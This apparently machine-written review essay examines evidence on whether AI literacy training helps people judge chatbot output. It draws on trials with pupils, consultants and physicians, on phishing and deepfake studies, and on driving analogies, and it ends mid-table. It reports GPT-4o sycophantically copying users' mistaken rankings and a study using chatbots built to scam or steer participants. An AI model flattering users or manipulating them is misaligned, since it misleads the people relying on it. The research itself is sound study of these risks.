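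The sycophancy lesson reduced the most obvious kind of copying, in which GPT-4o placed a mistaken item at exactly the same rank as the user had. The odds of this fell to about a quarter of what they would have been without the lesson (interval 0.09 to 0.73). But GPT-4o still repeated as many of the users' mistaken items, and the final rankings were no more accurate, so an evaluation that measured only exact copying would have made the lesson look successful.

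Some of the improvement may also be regression to the mean, because the sycophancy group's conversations began with more copying than the other group's on a related measure. Both groups received AI literacy teaching, so the experiment cannot show whether such teaching is better than none. It does suggest that better prompts alone will not stop a chatbot from passing a user's mistakes back as advice.

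### Practice and what carries over

Most of these lessons gave people something to read or watch but no practice in judging answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a two-hour workshop that did include practice, for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how chatbots work and fail, discussed flawed answers as a class, and worked in small groups on improving prompts and checking the results. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, although they had not practised on science in the workshop.

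Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts were good, and half were weak because they left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for pupils who had not. After accepting a weak prompt, workshop pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. Workshop pupils therefore accepted roughly 21 percent of the weak prompts without asking a follow-up question, compared with about 48 percent for the others. They also scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3.

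This looks more like better judgment than general distrust, because workshop pupils accepted nearly as many of the good prompts as the others did (74.4 against 79.2 percent). But the evidence for better judgment is weak. The average d′, which measures how well pupils told good prompts from weak ones, was 0.53 for workshop pupils and 0.28 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. It also doesn't measure how well pupils told right answers from wrong ones.

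The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are more relevant. Workshop pupils' judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been good than other pupils' did, which suggests that they noticed poor answers. However, the researchers analysed these judgements only where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. Since the workshop affected which prompts pupils accepted, the comparison has the same weakness as comparing crashes only among licensed drivers.

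The school also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random. Of the 162 pupils who began the study, 27 who had attended the workshop (between 22 and 26 percent of that group) missed the test, and another 19 did not finish. If the absent pupils were less keen or less able than their classmates, the workshop would look better than it was. Clerc and colleagues had no earlier measure of science ability. Their statistics also treat pupils as independent although the school assigned them by class, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The gap in follow-up questions is so large that these problems may not explain all of it, but they could easily explain a one-point gap in the scores.

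Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on their doubts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study that gives some reason to think this matters. In the study, 77 people did quizzes, summaries and trip planning with a chatbot that included planted misinformation. People who accepted little of it read the task carefully and searched the material in detail. Those who accepted a lot of it often copied whole paragraphs, skipped the initial reading, and sometimes accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. The people who hesitated had some sense that something was wrong, so practice in stopping to check might help them more than further facts about hallucination. But the study compared different people, and those who read carefully may just be more careful in general.

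*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Chongqing, China, designed to test whether the effects of this kind of practice last. In the trial, 480 vocational students in 24 classes had four weekly 45-minute sessions on career decisions. Some classes had AI, some used a routine called TRACE, some had both and some had neither. TRACE takes students through defining the decision, reviewing the evidence, comparing alternatives, setting criteria, and then acting and updating. The teachers gradually withdrew its prompts over the four weeks.

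One main outcome was how well students made decisions without AI or TRACE, five days after their last supported test. The other was how they handled ten pieces of AI advice, some sound and some with factual errors, missing constraints, mismatched values or too little information. Every student who had trained with AI saw the same advice. To score on an item, students had to respond suitably to the advice, reach a sound decision and explain why. This makes it harder to score well through distrust alone, but a rise in under-reliance could still go unnoticed in the combined score unless responses to the sound advice are analysed separately.

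Xiong finished collecting data in May 2026 but has not yet published the results, which should be read with some caution. Xiong registered the trial publicly only at the end of August, so readers cannot check that the main outcomes were chosen beforehand. Of the 120 students with AI and TRACE, 114 took the test of judging AI advice, compared with only 103 of the 120 with AI alone. Each of the four groups also had only six classes. If classmates resemble each other even moderately, the 120 students in a group may provide about as much information as 40 independent ones.

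Some evidence suggests that support can have effects after it ends. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that people who had used a thinking aid on one task wrote better prompts and produced better work on the next task, without the aid. However, 37 percent of them still gave the AI just the wording of the second task, compared with 44 percent of those who had never had the aid, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The study measured the quality of their work, so it does not show whether they had become better at spotting errors.

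### Comparing the lessons

The experiments differ in so many ways that they cannot show which kind of teaching works best.

| Study | Length | Practice in training | Delay before test | Outcome | What had to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | About 4 minutes | None | None | Right and wrong answers accepted | General advice to maths puzzles |
| Vicente and Matute | A sentence or two | None in judging AI | None | Errors where the AI was right or wrong | A warning to work with and then without AI |
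| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two short videos | None reported | None reported | Copied mistakes and final rankings | Advice on prompts to new scenarios |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Group exercises | 2 days | Prompts accepted, follow-up questions, scores | Other subjects to science |
| Xiong | 3 hours over four weeks | Weekly decisions | 5 days, then a later test | Decisions without help and use of AI advice | Supported decisions to new ones |

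The workshop was the longest of the lessons with published results and had the clearest effects on behaviour. But it was also the only one without random assignment, and its pupils, tasks and outcomes were different. Vicente and Matute's brief warnings did better than Puppart and Aru's longer text, probably because Vicente and Matute's participants could check the AI's advice at a glance. How easily people can check an answer may matter more than how long the lesson takes. If so, courses should teach specific checks, such as looking up a cited case, and spend less time on the general point that AI makes mistakes.

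No published result covers a delay of more than two days after training. In DeKalb, the trained students' early advantage in crashes disappeared within a year, so an effect two days after a workshop is weak evidence of an effect months later. The tests also contained far more mistakes than many users now encounter. Half the solutions were wrong in Puppart and Aru's study, half the suggested prompts were weak in Clerc's, and one in six labels was wrong in Vicente and Matute's. When errors are rarer, people have less reason to stay alert, and unnecessary distrust does more harm. The studies also measured only surrogates for harm, since nobody lost money or received bad treatment from accepting a wrong answer.

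### People's ratings of their own AI literacy

Asking people afterwards whether they feel better informed is the easiest way to evaluate a course, but it is unreliable. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who read the full text rated themselves significantly higher on knowing how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they judged its solutions no better than the other students did.

In the French school, pupils' scores on the science problems had almost no correlation with their answers to a questionnaire about AI (r = 0.01) or with their ratings of how well they monitored their own thinking (r = 0.04). Neither questionnaire reliably predicted how pupils dealt with prompts and answers. Clerc and colleagues note that nobody had validated their AI questionnaire for this age group, so its questions may partly explain the weak results.

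Larger studies of adults also suggest that people are poor judges of their own AI literacy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared self-ratings with test scores and found an average correlation of 0.055 (interval −0.047 to 0.156), which would mean that self-ratings explain about 0.3 percent of the variation in scores. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same questionnaire, so the figure may not apply everywhere. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat higher correlations among 288 teachers, but Verí reports that they ranged only from 0.07 to 0.24.

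Verí describes a 20-question knowledge test whose scores predicted how well people performed tasks with AI, while their ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT did not. But Verí adds that people who are well informed about AI can still trust it when they shouldn't. An employer that wants to know whether a course improved its staff's judgement should therefore give them a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and record how many of each they accept.

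## Overconfidence in trained drivers and trained professionals

Confident people tend to take less care, so a course that raises confidence can do harm even if it teaches something useful. Road safety researchers have worried about this since they found that young men crashed more after training in skid control. Experiments with consultants and doctors suggest that AI training may carry a similar risk, but only one of these experiments randomly varied the training, and its results include no measure of confidence.

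### How confidence can outgrow skill

Suppose a driver can hold the car on an icy bend at up to 50 km/h, believes the limit is 52, and likes to stay 10 below that. The driver takes the bend at 42, with 8 km/h to spare. A skid course raises the true limit to 53, but the driver now believes it is 60 and takes the bend at 50. The driver is more skilled but less safe, because the margin has shrunk to 3 km/h.

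People who use AI make a similar choice when they decide whether to check an answer. Checking is worthwhile if:

share of answers wrong × (1 − chance of noticing an error without checking) × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

Users have to guess how likely they are to notice an error, and they use that guess to decide whether to check an answer. Suppose 10 percent of answers are wrong, a missed error costs $100, and a full check takes $5 worth of time and catches everything. A full check is then worthwhile for anyone who would notice fewer than half of the errors at a glance. The table shows how three hypothetical courses would affect the same user.

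| | Errors noticed at a glance | Errors the user expects to notice | Does the user check? | Errors missed per 100 answers | Total cost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 40% | Yes | 0 | $500 |
| Some skill, more confidence | 40% | 60% | No | 6 | $600 |
| Some skill, accurate confidence | 40% | 40% | Yes | 0 | $500 |
| Much more skill, accurate confidence | 60% | 60% | No | 4 | $400 |

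The course in the second row makes the user better at finding errors, but the number of errors that get through rises from zero to six, an increase that a quiz on finding errors would not detect.

The user in the last row is not overconfident. Skipping the check is sensible given the assumed effort of checking and harm from errors, yet four errors still get through. Psychologists call this risk compensation, in which people use part of a safety gain to go faster or save effort. It may be worthwhile if the user bears the harm from the errors, but a crash or a wrong diagnosis often hurts someone else. Teaching people to judge their own ability accurately would prevent the harm in the second row but not in the last.

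### Skid training and young men

On skid courses, drivers practise regaining control of a car on a slippery track. *Fase 2 i føreropplæringen* (Glad, 1988), an evaluation of Norway's training, found more crashes among young men. *The Effectiveness of Skid-Car Training for Teenage Novice Drivers in Oregon* (Jones, 1993) found the same, and Katila and colleagues reported a similar problem in Finland.

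*Conflicting Goals of Skid Training* (Katila, Keskinen and Hatakka, 1996) suggests a likely reason. The authorities want drivers to learn that ice is dangerous, and to slow down or stay at home. But drivers spend much of the course practising how to get out of a skid, and may conclude that they can now cope with ice. They may then go years without another skid, during which the skill fades and nothing corrects their confidence.

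More crashes could come from faster driving or from more trips in bad weather, and the crash figures alone cannot separate the two. Chance can also produce an increase in only one sex, though it is less likely to do so in three places. The Maryland trial found no overall increase in crashes among teenagers offered a skid lesson, but so few took it that the trial could easily have missed either a benefit or an increase among young men.

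*Young Drivers' Overestimation of Their Own Skill* (Gregersen, 1996) tested more directly whether the style of teaching affects confidence. It randomly assigned 53 learner drivers to one of two half-hour lessons in braking and swerving to avoid an obstacle. One lesson aimed to make them as good as possible at the manoeuvre, and the other to show them that their ability to do it in an emergency was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the learners who had trained for skill rated their ability higher than the others did, but they performed no better when tested.

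This is good evidence that a lesson can raise confidence without raising skill. It also suggests teaching people about their limits need not reduce their skill, although half an hour may be too short for a difference in skill to appear. The experiment did not measure crashes, and lower confidence does not guarantee fewer of them. In Gregersen's larger trial, learners with professional lessons were less overconfident than the others but had more crashes per kilometre in their first year.

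### Consultants who learned to prompt

The best evidence on whether AI training can backfire comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 385 consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at helping with. The other 373 worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

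The problem concerned an invented clothing company with three brands. Consultants had to recommend which brand the chief executive should invest in to increase revenue, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers tested the problem beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the material.

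The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to use it. The overview took about 30 minutes, according to Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*. Consultants learned how to write good prompts, saw this applied to a sample task, and then tried it on a task they had just finished without AI. Those about to do the business problem also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and were warned not to rely on it heavily for such work. The overview therefore taught consultants how to use AI and at least something about its limits, much as many AI literacy courses do.

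| Business problem | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Both groups with GPT-4 did significantly worse than the group without it, and together they were 19 percentage points less likely to give the right answer. The participants were capable and had a reason to try hard, because their results counted towards their bonuses.

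The further drop from 70.6 to 60 percent is less certain. Candelon and colleagues write that consultants with the overview did "considerably worse", but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The p-values in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' three analyses run from 0.08 to 0.10. A simple 95 percent interval calculated from the group sizes runs from 22 points worse with the overview to 1 point better. The overview may have done no harm, but it is very unlikely to have helped much on this problem, despite the explicit warning.

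Candelon and colleagues wondered whether the training had made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Consistent with this, consultants with the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference, although they could have taken up to an hour. But they may just have become quicker at writing prompts, or learned to hand over more of the analysis to GPT-4 without becoming any more confident in their own judgement. Nearly everyone with access to GPT-4 used it, so the overview could hardly have increased the number of users, but it could have changed how much of the work each person gave it.

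The overview did teach people to use GPT-4 better on tasks where GPT-4 was useful. On the shoe tasks, consultants with the overview averaged 5.86 out of 10, compared with 5.68 for those with GPT-4 alone and 4.38 for those without AI. The small gain from the overview was statistically significant, but only borderline when footwear design specialists regraded the work. An evaluator who tested the overview only on the shoe tasks would have recommended it.

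People checking the consultants' work might also have struggled to catch the mistakes. Graders who did not know the right answer scored how coherent and persuasive the recommendations were. Among consultants who got the answer wrong, those with GPT-4 scored at least a point higher than those without it. If a manager reviews a junior colleague's memo mainly for whether it makes sense, a course that encourages AI use could weaken that check too.

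The experiment included only one problem of this kind, and models have improved so much since 2023 that a current one might well solve it. The researchers also chose a problem that the model would get wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often the overview would do harm in ordinary work. If nine in ten tasks resembled the shoe tasks, the overview could still be worthwhile overall.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

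A half-hour overview is a weak version of AI literacy training. Physicians in Pakistan took a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports how 44 of them responded to flawed advice. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation over other evidence or one's own judgement.

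In a mid-2025 trial, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary medical resources. A randomly chosen 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other 22 received unaltered recommendations. Three other physicians graded the quality of the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group was which.

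Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (interval 8 to 20). Physicians who received flawed recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group.

Only half of the cases contained an error, so if the physicians did equally well on the other half, their scores on the flawed cases must have fallen by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by roughly 40 points among those who consulted it.

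These large losses show that physicians were still vulnerable to plausible mistakes after 20 hours of training. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced the losses. Untrained physicians might have lost twice as much, or no more. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with half-flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

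An earlier trial by the same team partly answers that. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* covers 58 physicians who had also taken AI training before being randomly assigned to work with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4 percent and those without it 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (interval 23 to 32). Both groups took about the same time per case.

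Physicians who received flawed advice in the later trial still scored about 31 points higher than physicians without AI in the earlier one. The later trial may have had easier cases or more generous grading, since its physicians with error-free advice scored 13.5 points higher than the AI users in the earlier trial. Subtracting those 13.5 points would leave the flawed-advice group at about 60 percent, still well above the 42.6 percent scored by physicians without AI. The comparison is rough because it involves different groups of physicians, but it suggests that even a very unreliable assistant may have been better than none for these physicians.

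Most assistants also make far fewer errors than the one in the later trial. If one case in 20 contained such an error, a 28-point loss on those cases would average 1.4 points over all cases, far less than the 27.5-point gain from having the model. But a few catastrophic diagnoses might barely change that average, and neither trial counted harm to patients.

In the earlier trial, the physicians also seem to have made too little use of good advice. The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher Ihsan Ayyub Qazi works, reports that physicians did better than the model in 31 percent of cases. Qazi attributes this to red flags and contextual details that the model seems to have missed. Still, these physicians would have scored higher overall if they had deferred to the model more often, so training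 that only made them more sceptical could have lowered their scores.

LUMS concludes that training in critical evaluation is essential for safe use. The earlier trial cannot support that either, because the physicians without AI had taken the same course as those with it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians who had no such course. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that was not significant. Training could explain some of the contrast with the earlier trial, where AI helped more, but nobody can say how much. The trials used different models, and the physicians without AI in the 2024 trial scored over 30 points higher than their counterparts in Pakistan, so AI had less room to help.

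A third trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help physicians who had already taken AI training. The 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

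The traffic light probably caused most of the effect, because it showed which particular answers to doubt, but the trial did not test it separately from the information about overall accuracy. A hospital might get more protection from building a second opinion into the software than from more hours of teaching, as long as the models that supply the second opinion do not make the same mistakes as the first model.

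The table sets the three physician trials beside the consultants' experiment. Only the consultants' experiment tested the effect of training.

| Participants | AI training | What the researchers varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 244 consultants with GPT-4 | 30 minutes, for a random half | The training | 10.6 points fewer correct answers (not significant) |
| 58 physicians | Everyone | Access to a language model | Scores 27.5 points higher |
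| 44 physicians | 20 hours, for everyone | Errors in half of the advice | Scores 14 points lower |
| 72 physicians | Everyone | Cues about accuracy, with half of the advice wrong | Scores 7.6 points higher |

### Does expertise protect people?

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that knowing a subject well only partly helps people notice wrong advice about it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

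| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate. With wrong ones, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong in more than half of the cases. Years of practice presumably helped them judge these images far more than a short course on AI could, so 20 hours of AI training should not be expected to remove the problem. However, wrong suggestions came unusually often, and the researchers had arranged for them to follow a run of correct ones.

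Medical students lack experience, and most have had little training in AI. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The students had not yet started clinical training and answered 25 multiple-choice questions like those in the US medical licensing exam, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026). Misleading explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

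Teng and colleagues infer that for novices the benefits of correct explanations do not outweigh the risks of misleading ones. Whether they do depends on how common each kind is. Even if a misleading explanation did ten times as much harm as a correct one did good, students would still gain overall if fewer than one in 11 explanations were misleading. With about 37 students in each group, the trial could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the correct explanations.

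The results for confidence are more worrying. AI explanations made students more confident, and those who received misleading ones tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Doubt prompts a student to look something up or ask a senior colleague, so an explanation that removes doubt can keep the student from correcting a mistake. The trial gave none of the students AI training, so it shows a problem that training would need to overcome, but not whether training can overcome it.

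In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits did not obviously overcome overconfidence. After the lecture, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. All the students attended the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

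### People who think they know about AI

AI can also distort people's estimates of their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people, using logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first experiment, people with AI scored about 3 points higher than an established norm for the test but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Normally the people who do worst on such a test overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern weakened or disappeared with AI.

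In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues report that people with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but less precise. This is consistent with learning about AI making people overconfident, but it is only a correlation, and nobody in the experiments received training.

There is also a simpler explanation. Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire that asked people to rate their own knowledge. People who are generally confident will probably claim to know a lot about AI and also expect a high score on a logic test. Because self-rated AI literacy is so weakly related to tested knowledge, the result may reflect general confidence more than understanding of AI.

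Some training makes people better judges of their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites an experiment by Kruger and Dunning in which a training session that improved people's skills also made them overestimate themselves less. This makes sense if recognising mistakes in a task takes some skill at it. Training is more likely to have this effect when anyone who knows the rules can easily see their mistakes, as in a logic puzzle. A driver who takes an icy bend too fast without crashing, or an analyst whose wrong recommendation nobody questions, may never learn of the mistake.

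The two school studies of AI literacy also differed in their effects on confidence. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, a short text made students feel more knowledgeable without improving their judgement of ChatGPT's answers. The French workshop changed how pupils dealt with weak prompts, but Clerc and colleagues found only a small overall shift in how pupils rated their own knowledge, confidence and attitudes. No single rating changed significantly after correction for the number tested. The questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change, but the workshop does not seem to have made pupils noticeably more confident. It had them discuss flawed answers and practise improving them, which is closer to Gregersen's training for insight than reading about errors is.

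## Recognising scams, fakes and persuasion made with AI

AI literacy courses cover deliberate harm, such as fraud with a cloned voice, as well as accidents such as hallucinations. Courses often group deliberate harm with users' own mistakes under the heading of misuse. Teaching is much more likely to reduce some kinds of misuse than others, depending on who misuses the AI and why.

### Errors, violations and deception

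Road safety researchers distinguish errors, such as misjudging a gap in traffic, from violations, such as knowingly exceeding the speed limit. Lessons can correct errors by supplying missing knowledge or skill. They help less with violations, because the driver already knows the rule and breaks it for some other reason, such as being late.

The same distinction applies to people who use AI. An employee who pastes patient records into a public chatbot, unaware of the rule against it, makes an honest error. A colleague who knows the rule and does it anyway to save an hour is deliberately misusing AI, as is a fraudster who clones a voice. A course could easily prevent the honest error. It might sway the colleague if it also offered an approved tool that was just as quick. It is unlikely to reform the fraudster and might even help them.

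Driving courses have done little to change motives. The long DeKalb course did not produce a lasting reduction in violations, and courses for licensed drivers reduced them only slightly. Nebraska's graduates committed fewer violations, but probably largely because rule-breakers avoided the course.

Teaching could plausibly help people who are deceived with AI, because their mistake is unintentional. But deceivers can adapt to the training, whereas icy roads don't get more slippery when drivers learn to handle them. A scammer whose emails stop working can write better ones, so a lesson that works this year may fail the next.

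### Phishing training at work

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Researchers have tested anti-phishing training on thousands of staff during their ordinary work. These trials were not about AI, but spotting a scam email takes much the same skill whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a short lesson, either a page to read or an exercise with questions. Staff in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

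On average across the trial's ten emails, 13.8 percent of the control group clicked, 1.7 percentage points more than in the groups given lessons. After adjustment, the lessons reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent (interval 5 to 14). This may understate the benefit, because the adjustment controls for how often people had clicked before, and the lessons could have prevented some of those earlier clicks. The comparison is otherwise fair, since it includes staff who never clicked and so never saw a lesson.

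The choice of email affected click rates much more than the training did. Only 1.8 percent of staff clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. The training reduced clicks on a fake login alert from 3.4 percent to about 1.1 percent, but made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email. If AI lets attackers write more emails as tempting as the vacation one, the extra clicks could easily outnumber those that the training prevents.

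A small reduction in clicks may also prevent few break-ins, because an attacker may need only one password. If ten people each receive an email and decide independently whether to click, cutting the click rate from 13.8 to 12 percent lowers the chance of at least one click from 77 to 72 percent. With a hundred people, a click is practically certain at either rate. Over the eight months, 56 percent of the staff clicked at least once.

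The effect was probably small partly because few people paid attention to the lessons. Staff completed only 24 percent of them and closed more than half within ten seconds. Those who had completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of later clicking than those who had seen one without finishing it. Completing a page of text brought no such advantage. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the exercise taught people something. But people had to answer every question to finish the exercise, so those who finished were probably more conscientious to begin with.

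All employees also took a yearly online security course, and how recently they had taken it made no measurable difference to their clicks. This comparison was not randomised. Since nearly everyone had presumably taken the course at some point, it shows only that any effect did not fade within a year. The course probably had little effect to begin with, because a larger effect would probably have faded in that time. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within four or five months.

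Ho and colleagues also describe two earlier randomised trials in workplaces. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those given lessons clicked on phishing emails more often than the rest. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference over three rounds of emails. In a later, smaller study by Lain's team, lessons reduced clicks slightly, but no more than emails that warned of consequences for failing again. Reminding people to be careful may therefore matter more than explaining how phishing works.

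People might even become less careful when clicking on a simulated scam email leads only to a lesson. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 simulated emails between 2016 and 2020. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the lesson after it raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that appealed to emotion or urged staff to report suspicious emails largely removed the increase. However, everyone who clicked got a lesson, so we cannot tell from the records whether people would have done better or worse without one.

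### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether understanding AI helps people resist it. In its 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the responses that earn the highest reward. They also see how a model picks up stereotypes and learns to appeal to people's emotions.

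Of 274 American adults, 141 did the tutorial and 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots built to persuade. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means it could, and one steered people towards "featured" hotels.

| | Video | LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated AI literacy (10 to 70) | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| Trust in AI afterwards (1 to 7) | 4.54 | 4.70 |
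| Donated to the charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Paid the scam chatbot | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Chose the hotel the chatbot promoted | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| Persuaded, all three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The tutorial significantly raised self-rated literacy. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The overall fall in persuasion was only just significant (p = 0.045), and it was not significant for any of the three chatbots on its own. Fan and colleagues excluded 37 people who failed an attention check after talking to the chatbot. With a result this close to the threshold, those exclusions could have determined whether it was significant.

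People who did the LLMimic tutorial were about 6 percentage points less likely to pay the scammer than people who watched the video, and about 7 points less likely to give to charity. This looks like general resistance to persuasion, a possibility Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The amounts paid are more encouraging. Counting those who paid nothing, people in the LLMimic group gave the scammer an average of $11, compared with $20 in the video group, and gave the charity $50, compared with $47. That would suggest better judgement, but only 11 people in each group paid the scammer, so the difference could easily be chance. Participants also knew the money was imaginary.

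If the tutorial did help, it apparently did not do so by making people feel more literate. People who rated their own AI literacy higher were no better at resisting the chatbots, and the tutorial did not significantly raise people's ratings of their ability to notice and prevent AI's influence on their decisions.

### AI-made faces

People are generally poor at spotting AI-made media. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake*, cite a review of 56 studies in which average accuracy was 55.5 percent. In several recent experiments, researchers have tried to improve accuracy by teaching people to look for visible faults, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merges with the skin.

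Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, randomly assigned 184 people to a training session or a coffee break halfway through a test. Afterwards, the trained group correctly identified 79 percent of the fake faces, compared with 58 percent for the untrained group, but only 63 percent of the real faces, compared with 78 percent. These averages give a d′, a measure of how well people tell real faces from fake ones, of 1.15 with training and 0.99 without. The difference in overall accuracy (71 against 68 percent) was not statistically significant. Training therefore mostly made people more inclined to call any face fake.

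Half of the faces in the test were fake. If only 5 in every 100 were fake, the trained group would catch about four of the fakes instead of three, but would also wrongly suspect about 35 real people instead of 21. Someone who screens profiles for fraud might accept that trade-off, but it would not be worthwhile for most people looking at photos online.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that about five minutes of training made people better at telling AI-generated faces from real ones, though from a very low start. Untrained viewers judged AI-generated faces to be real more often than they did real photographs (d′ = −0.49, where 0 is chance). Trained viewers did no better than guessing (d′ = −0.07). When viewers had to pick the fake from a pair, so that a general tendency to call faces fake could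 not help them, accuracy was 42 percent without training and 48 percent with it. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good with faces, scored 54 percent without training and 64 percent with it. Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately rather than assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The most encouraging result comes from *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025), which compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans. The lessons, which included written tips, a game and practice with feedback, improved people's ability to tell real images from fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones.

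### Whether the gains survive newer generators

Different image generators leave different faults in their images. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, randomly assigned 524 people to one of five generators and one of two kinds of training. General training covered faults from all five generators, and specific training covered only faults from the generator the person would be tested on. The table shows how accurately people judged single faces, half of which were real.

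| Generator | General training, before and after | Specific training, before and after |
|---|---|---|
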